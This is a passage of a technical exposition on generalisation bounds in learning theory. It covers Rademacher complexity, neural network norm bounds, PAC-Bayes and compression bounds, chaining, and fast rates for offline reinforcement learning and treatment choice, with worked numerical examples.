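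Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that the regret is at most $2H\sqrt{C_\mu E}$ when the Bellman error is E (they maximise rewards, so their signs are reversed). The coverage constant $C_\mu$ is the largest ratio of any policy's probability of reaching a state and action to the probability of that state and action in the data. They assume n independent records for each step, each containing a state, an action, a cost and the next state.

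Estimating the Bellman error by replacing the expectation with the value of the one recorded next state adds the variance of that value to the estimate. Suppose the remaining cost after today is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The correct prediction of 5 then misses by 5 every time, so the estimate is 5² = 25 although the Bellman error is zero. A wrong value function that assigns similar costs to all next states can have a lower estimated error.

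If a simulator can draw two independent next states from the same starting point, half the squared difference between their values estimates the variance, and we can subtract it. Vector contraction then bounds the excess Bellman error by the Rademacher complexity of the value functions. A warehouse's records, however, contain only one next state for each starting point, and the excess error can then be large even when the class is small. For any learning method, Duan and colleagues construct a problem with S states and only two candidate value functions in which the expected excess is at least of order $\min(1,\sqrt S/n)$. The data can separate variance from error only if states repeat, which hardly happens before n reaches about √S, or a million records when there are $10^{12}$ states.

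Fitted Q-iteration avoids this problem by working backwards. It fits the last value function to the last costs, keeps it fixed, and uses it to compute targets for the step before. The variance of the targets is then the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice. But for every function in the next class, each class must contain an approximation to the resulting right-hand side of the Bellman equation with mean squared error at most ε.

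Contraction now applies directly. Predictions and targets lie between −H and H, so the squared error has a slope of at most 4H. Symmetrisation doubles this to 8H, and averaging over the H steps cancels the H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$E\;\le\;\varepsilon+8\sum_{h=1}^HR_n(F_h)+4H^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2H/\delta)}n},$$

where $F_h$ is the class of value functions at step h. The proof treats the next value function as fixed, so it needs a separate sample for each step. In whole episodes, the state that ends one step begins the next, and the fitted function depends on both. The distributor could use different episodes for different steps, at the price of having only n/H for each.

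With ten steps, a million records for each, and linear value functions whose features have length at most 1 and whose weights have length at most 10, each complexity is at most 0.01. The bound on E is then 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2 if ε = 0. Even with perfect coverage, $C_\mu=1$, the regret bound is 30, while the total cost never exceeds 10. Because of the square root, the regret bound falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, so reducing it to 1 would take about 760,000 times as much data.

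Localisation improves the rate by considering only functions close to the best one in the class. The variance of the difference in squared error between a function and the best one is at most $16H^2$ times their mean squared distance, so the comparison becomes less noisy as the fit improves. With d features, the functions within mean squared distance r of the best have complexity of at most $\sqrt{2dr/n}$. This equals r at the critical radius, $r^*=2d/n$. If ε = 0, Duan and colleagues then bound E by a constant times

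$$H\sum_{h=1}^Hr_h^*+\frac{H^2\ln(H/\delta)}n.$$

For d = 10 and the numbers above, this expression is 0.0025. The regret bound is then 1.0 times the square root of the unspecified constant, and it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

### Transformers and pooled tasks

Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, extend this analysis to Transformers, the type of network used in language models. These policies take the entire history as input before each action. The data need to cover only what an optimal policy would do, whereas Duan and colleagues require coverage of every policy. But the new bound contains √L, where 1/L is the smallest positive probability of any history and action in the data. If the old policy chose between two quantities at random on each of 20 days, √L is at least 1,024.

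The main statistical term for T steps is $\sqrt L\,T^2(2\ln(2T/\delta)/n)^{1/4}$. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, with 200 steps and 100,000 episodes, this term is about 4,600 even with L = 1, although the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 400. They describe the factor T² as a conservative worst case. The Transformers learned useful policies from random behaviour. In a game where the agent searches a dark room for a hidden goal, average reward was 14.5 with the history and 0.4 without it.

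Pooling data from several tasks is another way to reduce complexity. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, study m tasks whose value functions share the same features but have separate weights. For finite classes Φ of features and Ψ of weights, the logarithm of the number of combinations is $\ln|\Phi|+m\ln|\Psi|$. With n records per task, the bound on the mean squared error is proportional to

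$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|\Phi|}{nm}+\frac{2\ln|\Psi|}n},$$

leaving out the confidence term. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj describe the rate as $1/\sqrt{nm}$, but that applies only to the shared features. If ln|Φ| = 10,000, ln|Ψ| = 10 and n = 1,000, the expression is 4.5 for one task and 0.47 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.14.

### A bound from the norms of the layers

To use any of these results for networks, we need the complexity of a network class. A bound based on the number of weights is unlikely to be useful, because even a modest policy with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 70,000 weights. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky, instead bounds the complexity using the sizes of the weights.

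Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a function that never increases distances, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Let $s_i$ be the spectral norm of layer i's matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Let $b_i$ be the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in layer i.

We cover one layer by approximating its matrix with an average of k matrices that each have a single non-zero entry. If no layer is wider than W, there are at most $2W^2$ such matrices up to scale, and so at most $(2W^2)^k$ averages. For inputs of length t, a suitable average has an error of at most $tb_i/\sqrt k$. Setting this error to $\varepsilon_i$ gives a cover whose log size is about $(tb_i/\varepsilon_i)^2\ln(2W^2)$.

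The earlier layers can lengthen a unit input to the product of their spectral norms, and the later layers can magnify the error by the product of theirs. Dividing the total error ε among the layers in the best way gives

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K=\sqrt{\ln(2W^2)}\;\prod_is_i\;\Big(\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

In Dudley's integral, $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ is then at most K/ε. The best place to stop the integral is $\alpha=3K/\sqrt n$, and for outputs of size at most B,

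$$\hat R_n\;\le\;\frac{12K}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\ln\frac{B\sqrt n}{6K}\Big),$$

provided that n is large enough for α to be at most B/2. The number of weights enters only through the logarithm of the width.

The norms are still large in practice. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky let $b_i$ measure the distance from weights fixed in advance, such as the random initial weights. If a network has three layers of width 256, each with a spectral norm of 2, and training moves each unit's weight vector by 0.1, then K is about 1,830. Reducing $12K/\sqrt n$ to 0.1 then requires 48 billion observations.

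### Measuring sensitivity on the data

A product of norms is the most that the layers could stretch an input if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Ten such pairs do the same, but the product of their norms is $10^{20}$.

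The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to one layer's output, at a given input. Its norm measures how much the later layers magnify a small error in that layer's output for that input. In *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019), Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma replaced the products of spectral norms with Jacobian norms and the lengths of the hidden vectors, both measured on the training data. If these norms and lengths are all 1 in the example, K falls from about 1,830 to about 460, ignoring some further terms in their bound. For ten layers with spectral norms of 2, the same replacement reduces K by a factor of 512.

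These measured constants differ from one network to another, so they cannot be used directly as weights in the contraction lemma, as the distributor's unit costs were. A network could also have small Jacobians on the sample and large ones elsewhere. Wei and Ma's solution, which resembles the margin loss for routes, is to raise the loss towards its maximum wherever a Jacobian or hidden vector exceeds a chosen limit. This makes the new loss Lipschitz for every network in the class, and it leaves the sample loss unchanged for a network that stays below the limits on the sample. They also penalised large Jacobians during training, and test performance improved.

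### Networks that fit random labels

The main objection to all such bounds is that large networks can fit noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. With the correct labels and no regularisation, it classified about 86% of new photographs correctly. When they replaced every label with a random one, the same network learned all 50,000 random labels.

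As we saw for coin-flip labels, a class that can fit any labels has complexity ½, so the bound on the gap is 1. The actual gap with correct labels was 0.14.

One reply is that training does not reach every network in the class. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky found that networks trained on random labels have much larger norms relative to their margins than networks trained on correct ones. A bound that uses the norms after training can differ between the two cases. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* applies this idea to networks with one hidden layer, using how far the weights move during training.

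Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that this reply can fail. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), they construct problems in which every rule that training reaches is nearly perfect, yet no useful uniform bound holds for these rules. A simplified version of their linear example has n = 1,000 observations with labels y of +1 or −1. Each observation x consists of a signal ys, with $s^2=1/(2n)$, and a noise vector ξ with D = 100,000 independent normal entries of variance 1/D. Training averages the observations multiplied by their labels, which gives the weights

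$$w=\Big(s,\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\xi_i\Big).$$

The rule predicts the sign of w·x. For a new observation, y(w·x) has mean 1/(2n) = 0.0005 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{nD}=0.0001$. The prediction is wrong only if this value is negative, which means falling more than five standard deviations below the mean. This happens about three times in ten million.

Reversing the noise vector in every training observation gives a sample that is exactly as likely as the original, but the rule is wrong on almost all of it. Each observation's own noise added about 1/n to y(w·x) in the original sample and subtracts the same amount in the reversed one, which leaves y(w·x) at about −1/(2n).

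For nearly every sample, training on the reversed sample would produce a rule with a true error near 0 and an error near 1 on the actual sample. The expected largest value of $\hat C(\pi)-C(\pi)$ is therefore close to 1, even among the rules that training reaches. Twice the Rademacher complexity also bounds this expected value, so the complexity must be at least about ½. The gap as we define it, $C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)$, is never much above 0 for these rules because their true errors are near 0, but the bound is the same in both directions because Rademacher complexity uses random signs.

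Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a real network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it misclassified every moved point. On handwritten digits, norm-based bounds grew as they added training data, while the test error fell.

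### Counting compressed models

Another reply replaces the trained network with a compressed version and returns to the union bound for a finite list. Give each possible rule a binary code in advance, such that no code is the beginning of another. A rule whose code has ℓ bits gets a failure probability of $\delta2^{-\ell}$. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

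$$C(\pi)\;\le\;\hat C(\pi)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ell\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the example above, we can drop the noise weights and keep only the signal. Naming one of the 100,001 coordinates and a sign takes 18 bits, which gives a bound of 0.088 for a rule that makes no errors.

Language models are a favourable case because they are trained on so much data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Marc Finzi, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on the amount of text that makes best use of a given amount of computing, which is roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the square root in the formula is then 0.26 for a model of any size. The paper improves on this with an inequality that uses the variance of the loss instead of its range. Its bounds get tighter with scale because larger models have a lower variance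 and lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded.

Tokens in a text are not independent, so these bounds compare each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. These differences have mean zero whatever the preceding text, so their sum is a martingale, and martingale inequalities replace Hoeffding's inequality. The guarantee covers fresh continuations of passages in the training data but not new documents.

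In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues had earlier treated whole documents as the independent observations. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (about 124 million weights), allowing only low-rank changes within a random subspace, and then rounded the result. Their bound on the loss was 12.1 bits per token. Guessing evenly among all tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, so the bound is informative, though far above the actual loss of such models. Without the restrictions on training, the bound was 71 bits.

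Control policies have far fewer independent observations than language models. At 4 bits per weight, the distributor's network of 70,000 weights would need 1.4 million episodes to match a language model's bound of 0.26.

### A PAC-Bayes bound for control policies

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the code with a probability distribution. The learner fixes a prior distribution μ over weights before seeing the data, then chooses a posterior ρ and draws the policy's weights from ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖μ), which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, replaces the logarithm of the number of rules. If μ is uniform over N rules and ρ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln N.

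Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove such a bound for n episodes of H steps. They discount rewards, so that a reward after k steps counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected return of the drawn policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no further below its sample return than

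$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{n(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\mu)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}\delta\Big)}.$$

The factor τ grows with the mixing time, the number of steps after which the current state says almost nothing about the starting state.

Zitouni and colleagues build the bound into the training of four simulated robots and plot the guaranteed return next to the measured return. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the guarantee became informative within 100,000 steps and then rose along with performance. They also fixed τ at values from 1 to 1,000 and report that the guarantee remained meaningful at every value. But by their definition τ is never below 4, so the guarantee for τ = 1 is too optimistic.

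We can calculate the bound from their settings of 100 episodes, 500 steps, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. The discounted return is at most 99.3. The table also shows the result of treating each episode as a single observation with this range, an approach that requires no mixing time.

| Amount subtracted from the sample return | KL = 0 | KL = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 4 | 2.3 | 14 |
| τ = 1,000 | 36 | 227 |
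| Whole episodes | 16 | 101 |

The mixing time τ improves the bound only if it is below 196. The divergence from the prior matters just as much. Moving 70,000 weights by one standard deviation each would make this divergence 35,000. To keep it small, Zitouni and colleagues repeatedly move the prior towards the current policy, and they collect fresh episodes for the bound.

The proof has a gap when the episodes come from a different policy and must be weighted. It assumes that changing step h changes an episode's return by at most $\gamma^{h-1}$, but changing one action changes the weight of the whole episode, and therefore every weighted reward in it. The calculation for whole episodes is still valid if the weighted returns stay between 0 and 99.3.

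The algorithm fits the posterior on some of the fresh episodes and computes the bound on the rest. Hoeffding's inequality is enough for episodes that played no part in choosing the posterior. Running policies drawn from the posterior on 100 new episodes gives a guarantee 10.7 below the measured average, with no divergence or mixing-time terms. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore most useful when new episodes are too hard to collect to set aside for a test.

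## How the richness of the set of decisions determines which bound is sharper

As the distance ε shrinks, covering numbers grow at very different speeds in the cases so far. A list of 50 prices never needs a cover with more than 50 members. The purchase patterns for any price need about 1/(2ε²). For the neural networks of the last section, the logarithm of the covering number is itself proportional to 1/ε². We can compare such classes by a single exponent p, assuming that costs are at most 1 in size and that

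$$\ln N(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^{-p}.$$

Suppose the distributor's order can be any function of one feature, temperature, that changes by at most one unit per unit of temperature, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To cover these rules, we can cut the temperature range into 1/ε intervals and round the orders to multiples of ε. From one interval to the next, a rounded order goes up one step, goes down one step or stays the same. That allows about $3^{1/\varepsilon}$ rounded rules. The logarithm of this number is proportional to 1/ε, so p = 1. With d features there are $\varepsilon^{-d}$ cells instead of 1/ε intervals, and p = d. Smoother rules are easier to cover. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) gives p = d/s for functions of d features with s bounded derivatives, so p is 1 for four features with four bounded derivatives, the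 same as for one feature with one.

### One cover or many

As for prices, we can apply Massart's lemma to a single cover and add the rounding error:

$$\hat R_n\;\le\;\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\varepsilon)}n}=\varepsilon+\frac{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon^{-p/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The two terms are of the same order when ε is of order $n^{-1/(p+2)}$, so the bound shrinks at this rate. For a finite set we can take ε = 0, which gives Massart's lemma.

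Dudley's bound contains the integral of $\varepsilon^{-p/2}$ from α to ½. For p below 2, the integral stays finite as α goes to zero, and the bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$. At p = 2 we get the bound for neural networks with K = B = 1, which falls as $\ln n/\sqrt n$. For p above 2, the integral grows like $\alpha^{1-p/2}$. Balancing the integral term against 4α gives α of order $n^{-1/p}$, and the bound falls at that rate. At this distance the cover has about $e^n$ members, roughly as many as there are patterns of signs, so finer covers no longer help.

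The table gives both bounds for a million observations, with the features from the distributor's example.

| p | Orders depend on | One cover | Dudley | One cover, n = 1 million | Dudley, n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one feature | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 2 | two features | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}\ln n$ | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| 4 | four features | $n^{-1/6}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.21 | 0.41 |

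Dudley's bound has the better rate in every row, but because of its constants it becomes the smaller bound only at about 130,000 observations for p = 1, 860,000 for p = 2 and nearly six billion for p = 4. These samples are still far smaller than the $10^{98}$ customers required before it improved on Massart's lemma for prices, because here it improves the power of n and not only a logarithm.

Dudley's integral also improves the rate for rules that may jump but never decrease. If the distributor's order never falls as temperature rises, ln N(ε) is at most about (ln n)/ε. Kakade derives a rate of $(\ln n/n)^{1/3}$ from one cover and a faster rate of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ from Dudley's integral.

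On a finite set, Dudley's integral can improve on Massart's lemma only if the vectors lie close together. UC San Diego's *MATH 281C* notes that the covering number never exceeds the size N of the set, so the integral recovers the $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ of Massart's lemma up to a constant. With the constants used here, the bound from the integral is 4.2 times Massart's.

### Mixtures of a few policies

Massart's lemma can also give the sharper bound for an infinite class. Suppose the distributor has K = 100 ordering rules and each morning draws one of them at random, with fixed probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_K$. There are infinitely many such mixtures. The expected cost of a mixture is the weighted average of the costs of its base rules, so its signed average is the same weighted average of their signed averages. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so for any pattern of signs one of the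 100 base rules attains the supremum. The mixtures therefore have the same complexity as the base rules, which is at most $\sqrt{\ln K/(2n)}$ for costs between 0 and 1, or 0.015 for 10,000 observations.

The same argument works if the distributor averages the 100 recommended orders instead of drawing one. The cost is then no longer linear in the weights, but the averaged order is, and contraction lets us work with orders instead of costs.

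Dudley's integral requires a cover of all the mixtures. A mixture can be approximated by the average of k base rules drawn from it at random. For centred costs, some such average has an error of at most $1/(2\sqrt k)$. There are at most $K^k$ such averages, so ln N(ε) is at most about $\ln K/(4\varepsilon^2)$. This is the case p = 2, and Dudley's bound is about 0.39. For the 100 base rules alone, the bound would be 0.064.

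A better cover would not remove the problem. Lecture notes from the University of Washington work out the case where the K cost vectors are orthogonal and equally long, with normal multipliers in place of signs. The true value is of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$, but even with the smallest possible covers, Dudley's integral is at least of order $(\ln K)^{3/2}$, which loses a factor of order $\ln K$.

### Sudakov's lower bound and generic chaining

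A lower bound shows where the loss comes from. Let independent standard normal values replace the signs, and take M vectors that are all at least ε apart. The signed averages of any two of them differ by a normal value with a standard deviation of at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. By a comparison theorem for normal variables, the expected maximum is at least that of M independent normal values with standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2n}$. For large M this is close to

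$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}n}.$$

Sudakov's lower bound holds for every distance ε, so we can use the ε that makes it largest. On a graph of $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ against ε, this largest value corresponds to the area of the largest rectangle that fits under the curve, while Dudley's bound is a multiple of the whole area under the curve.

For p below 2, the rectangles shrink by a fixed factor each time the distance halves, so their total area is at most a constant times the area of the largest one, and Dudley's bound has the right order. At p = 2, all the rectangles have the same area, so the two bounds can differ by a factor equal to the number of scales, which is of order ln n.

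The true rate can lie anywhere in this range. For the mixtures, Sudakov's bound is correct up to a constant factor. For orders that depend on two features spread evenly over a square, the true rate is $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, so Dudley's bound is too large by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$. This rate follows from a 1984 theorem by Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Gábor Tusnády on matching random points.

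Michel Talagrand's generic chaining closes the gap for normal multipliers. Choose sets $T_0,T_1,T_2,\dots$ of vectors, where $T_0$ has one member and $T_j$ has at most $2^{2^j}$. Up to a constant, the expected supremum is at most

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\,\sup_{a\in A}\sum_{j\ge0}2^{j/2}\,\|a-T_j\|,$$

where $\|a-T_j\|$ is the distance from a to the nearest member of $T_j$. Dudley's bound has the supremum inside the sum, so it picks the worst vector afresh at every level. Talagrand proved that with the best choice of sets, the version with the supremum outside is exact up to a constant.

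Equal mixtures of k base rules show why the order matters. If the base rules' cost vectors are orthogonal, the mixture's cost vector is shorter than theirs by a factor of $\sqrt k$, so even the zero vector approximates it fairly well. An approximating set with about $K^k$ members can contain the mixture exactly. The terms for this mixture therefore grow until the sets reach that size and are zero afterwards, and their sum is of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$. Mixtures with a different k have their largest terms at a different level, and Dudley's bound adds up all these largest terms even though they come from different mixtures.

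Random signs can give a smaller value than normal multipliers. Suppose 10,000 rules are applied to n = 10,000 observations, and each rule has a loss of 1 on its own observation and 0 on the others. The largest average of the multiplied losses is almost always 1/n with signs and about 3.9/n with normal multipliers. Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała proved in 2014 that combining generic chaining with a direct bound on the sum of absolute values is exact for signs, again up to a constant. These results settle the order of the complexity in principle, but good sets $T_j$ are hard to find and the constants are large.

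### When only the near-optimal rules matter

Even the exact complexity can be a poor guide to regret. Suppose the firm from the earlier example chooses between two delivery companies that cost 100 and 110 euros a day on average, with independent costs and a standard deviation of 20 euros each. After 25 days, it picks the wrong one with a probability of about 4%, so its expected regret is 0.39 euros a day. After 100 days, its expected regret is 0.002 euros a day. Quadrupling the data cuts expected regret by a factor of nearly 200 but only halves a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

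Bounds based on the whole class allow for sampling errors in bad rules that the firm would hardly ever choose. To get a sharper bound by focusing on the good rules, we need those rules to resemble one another, so that their costs on the same observations differ little.

Suppose a trial assigns each patient's treatment by coin flip, and costs are centred to lie between −½ and ½. Suppose also that treatment changes the expected cost of every kind of patient by at least h = 0.2, up or down, and that a list of 50 rules includes the ideal one, which treats exactly the patients who benefit. A rule that disagrees with the ideal rule about a share q of patients has a regret ρ of at least hq. Its weighted cost differs from that of the ideal rule only for those patients, and by at most 1, so the variance of the difference is at most q, and therefore at most ρ/h = 5ρ.

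Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, bounds the probability that such a rule looks at least as good as the ideal rule on the sample by

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{n\rho^2}{2\cdot5\rho+\frac43\rho}\Big)=e^{-n\rho/11.3}.$$

One factor of ρ cancels. A union bound over the 49 other rules then gives a regret of at most 11.3 ln(49/0.05)/n = 78/n with probability 95%. For 10,000 patients this bound is 0.008, compared with 0.037 from Hoeffding's inequality. For a million patients the two bounds are 0.00008 and 0.0037.

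### Local Rademacher complexity and its fixed point

For infinite classes, *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) replaces the union bound with the complexity of a small part of the class. The excess cost of a rule is its cost minus the cost of the best rule in the class, and the regret is the expected excess cost. Suppose that for every rule the mean squared excess cost is at most V times the regret. In the trial, V = 5.

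Let ψ(r) be V times the Rademacher complexity of the excess costs whose mean square is at most r, or an upper bound on this. (The class must also include scaled-down copies of the excess costs, which make ψ(r)/√r non-increasing.) The critical radius r* is the positive solution of

$$\psi(r^*)=r^*.$$

The equation describes a bound that we can tighten repeatedly. If we know that the chosen rule has a mean squared excess of at most r, only rules within that radius matter, and their sampling errors are of order ψ(r)/V. The regret is then of that order too, which limits the mean squared excess to about ψ(r). If ψ(r) is smaller than r, we can repeat the argument with the smaller radius, until the improvement stops at r*.

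For excess costs between −1 and 1, the theorem by Bartlett and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule with the lowest sample cost has regret of at most

$$\frac{6r^*}V+\frac{(22+5V)\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

Now take treatment rules with VC dimension d. If we treat mean squares on the sample as equal to the true ones, the usual count of patterns and Massart's lemma with radius $\sqrt{nr}$ give

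$$\psi(r)=V\sqrt{\frac{2r\,d\ln(en/d)}n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r^*=\frac{2V^2d\ln(en/d)}n.$$

The regret is of order $Vd\ln(n/d)/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. The full proof must also allow for mean squares that are larger on the sample, which increases the constant but not the rate.

For V = 5 and d = 10, the term 6r*/V is 0.47 with 10,000 patients, compared with 0.13 from counting patterns over the whole class. With a million patients, the values are 0.0075 and 0.016. The local bound becomes smaller at around 200,000 patients, or more with the larger constant.

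Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version in which the decision maker can compute the critical radius from the data, using rules close to the one with the lowest sample cost.

### Faster rates for treatment choice

Few treatments help or harm every patient by at least some minimum amount. A weaker margin condition limits only how many patients have effects close to zero. Under this condition, the share of patients whose effect is at most $u$ in size can be no more than $Cu^\kappa$. If effects have a bounded density around zero, the condition holds with $\kappa = 1$.

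Suppose again that the class contains the ideal rule, and that another rule disagrees with it about a share q of patients. If u satisfies $Cu^\kappa=q/2$, at least half of the disagreements concern patients with effects above u, so the regret is at least uq/2, which is of order $q^{(1+\kappa)/\kappa}$. The variance is therefore at most of order $\rho^\beta$ with β = κ/(1 + κ). For finite VC dimension, the fixed-point argument gives a regret of order $n^{-(1+\kappa)/(2+\kappa)}$, up to logarithms. This rate is $n^{-1/2}$ without a margin and $n^{-2/3}$ for κ = 1, and it approaches 1/n as κ grows. Kitagawa and Tetenov proved these faster rates for treatment choice. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) extends them to rules that must also perform well when the population shifts, although this requires a modified algorithm.

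Richness matters more here than it does for the global bound. For classes with entropy exponent p below 2, Girard and colleagues give the classical exponent as

$$n^{-1/(2-\beta+\beta p/2)}.$$

Without a margin, this is $n^{-1/2}$ for every such p. With β = 1, it is 1/n for p = 0 but only $n^{-2/3}$ for p = 1.

The class often does not contain the ideal rule, and it is hard to check whether it does. Suppose the ideal rule depends on both age and sex, but the hospital is allowed to use only one of them. "Treat the over-fifties" and "treat women" may then have the same expected loss while assigning different treatments to half the patients. Larger treatment effects do not reduce the sampling error in the estimated difference between the two rules' losses.

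Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, avoid the condition by letting a rule leave some patients undecided. An undecided patient counts as receiving a random treatment plus a small bonus b. The method finds the best rule on half of the data, collects all rules that perform almost as well, and abstains where they disagree with it. It uses the other half to choose among the resulting rules. If no treatment has a probability below η, the regret relative to the best ordinary rule is at most of order

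$$\frac{d\ln(n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{b\,\eta^2\,n}.$$

The bonus acts as a margin, because an undecided patient with an effect smaller than 2b does better than under either treatment. If every effect is at least h in size, the hospital can set b = h/2 and decide separately about the patients left undecided. Sawarni and colleagues show that this keeps the 1/n rate if any two rules disagree about at most a fixed number of patient types. Most classes with continuous features, including simple thresholds, don't meet that requirement. Alternatively, the hospital can estimate the effects for the undecided patients, and the rate then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

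### Adaptive experiments

*Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) proves that fast rates are possible even with dependent data from an adaptive experiment, provided that a margin condition holds and the class contains the ideal rule.

Girard and colleagues drop this requirement for an algorithm that also chooses the treatments as it learns. They instead require that, for any policy with regret ρ, the variance of the ratio between its treatment probabilities and those of the best policy in the class is at most of order $\rho^\beta$. With β = 1 and p = 0, total regret over T patients is of order $\ln^2T$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the usual guarantees. The policies must be randomised, in practice with probabilities that stay away from zero, and the class cannot contain two different policies that are tied for best.

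Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, assume that the smallest treatment probability for patient t is of order $t^{-a}$ for some a between 0 and 1, that outcomes are bounded, and that the sets of patients on which two rules disagree have finite VC dimension. The best worst-case rate is then $n^{-(1-a)/2}$. They show that for any fixed distribution, the expected regret divided by this rate goes to zero, even without a margin or a unique best rule.

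The proof is another localisation argument. As data accumulate, the chosen rule comes arbitrarily close to the set of best rules, even if it never settles on one of them. If it is within distance s of the set, the relevant complexity shrinks by a factor of order $s\sqrt{\ln(1/s)}$. This is consistent with the worst-case rate, because that rate allows a harder distribution for every sample size. But the result does not give a rate for the improvement, so the hospital cannot use it to compute a sample size. Luedtke and Chambaz proved an earlier result of this kind for independent records, but they did not bound the expected regret.

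The small improvement matters for confidence intervals, whose width shrinks at the worst-case rate. Whitehouse and colleagues learn a rule from past patients and evaluate it on later ones, and their method requires the regret to be negligible compared with the interval's width. They simulated a treatment that helps 40% of people, harms 30% and does nothing for the rest, so infinitely many rules are optimal. When they chose and evaluated a rule on the same data, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 51% to 66% of the time. With their method, coverage was close to 95% for values of a up to 0.25, but only 77% to 82% for a = 0.5, where regret fell more slowly.

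### Faster rates for linear optimisation

For routes, the margin is the difference in expected time between the best route and the next best. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) assume that the margin lies between 0 and $u$ with probability at most of order $u^\kappa$. They compare two ways of choosing a prediction model. One minimises the travel time of the resulting routes on the sample, and the other fits the travel times by least squares and ignores the routes.

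| Method | Any κ | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the sample cost of the routes | $n^{-(1+\kappa)/(2+\kappa)}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| Predict by least squares, then optimise | $n^{-(1+\kappa)/2}$ | $n^{-1}$ |

Both rates omit logarithmic factors and require the class of models to contain the true expected times. Minimising the sample cost also requires that ties have probability zero. Least squares requires that a small average prediction error imply a small error for almost every set of features. Prediction errors are then of order $1/\sqrt n$, and they change the route only if the margin is no larger than that. The margin is this small with probability of order $n^{-\kappa/2}$, and a changed route then raises the expected cost by at most order $n^{-1/2}$. The product of these two orders is the rate in the table.

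Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. A decision z between −1 and 1 incurs a loss of Yz, where Y is x plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. Each model predicts Y as x − θ, and θ = 0 is correct. A wrong θ reverses the decision for x between 0 and θ, which gives a regret of θ²/2.

Least squares estimates θ with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so its expected regret is 1/(2n). Minimising the sample cost uses only the observations whose decisions change. The average excess cost of a small positive θ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2\theta/n}$, which is larger than its mean θ²/2 until θ reaches about $2n^{-1/3}$, so errors of that size are common and the regret is of order $n^{-2/3}$. In simulations with up to 2,048 observations, regret fell as $n^{-1.02}$ for least squares and as $n^{-0.67}$ for the sample cost.

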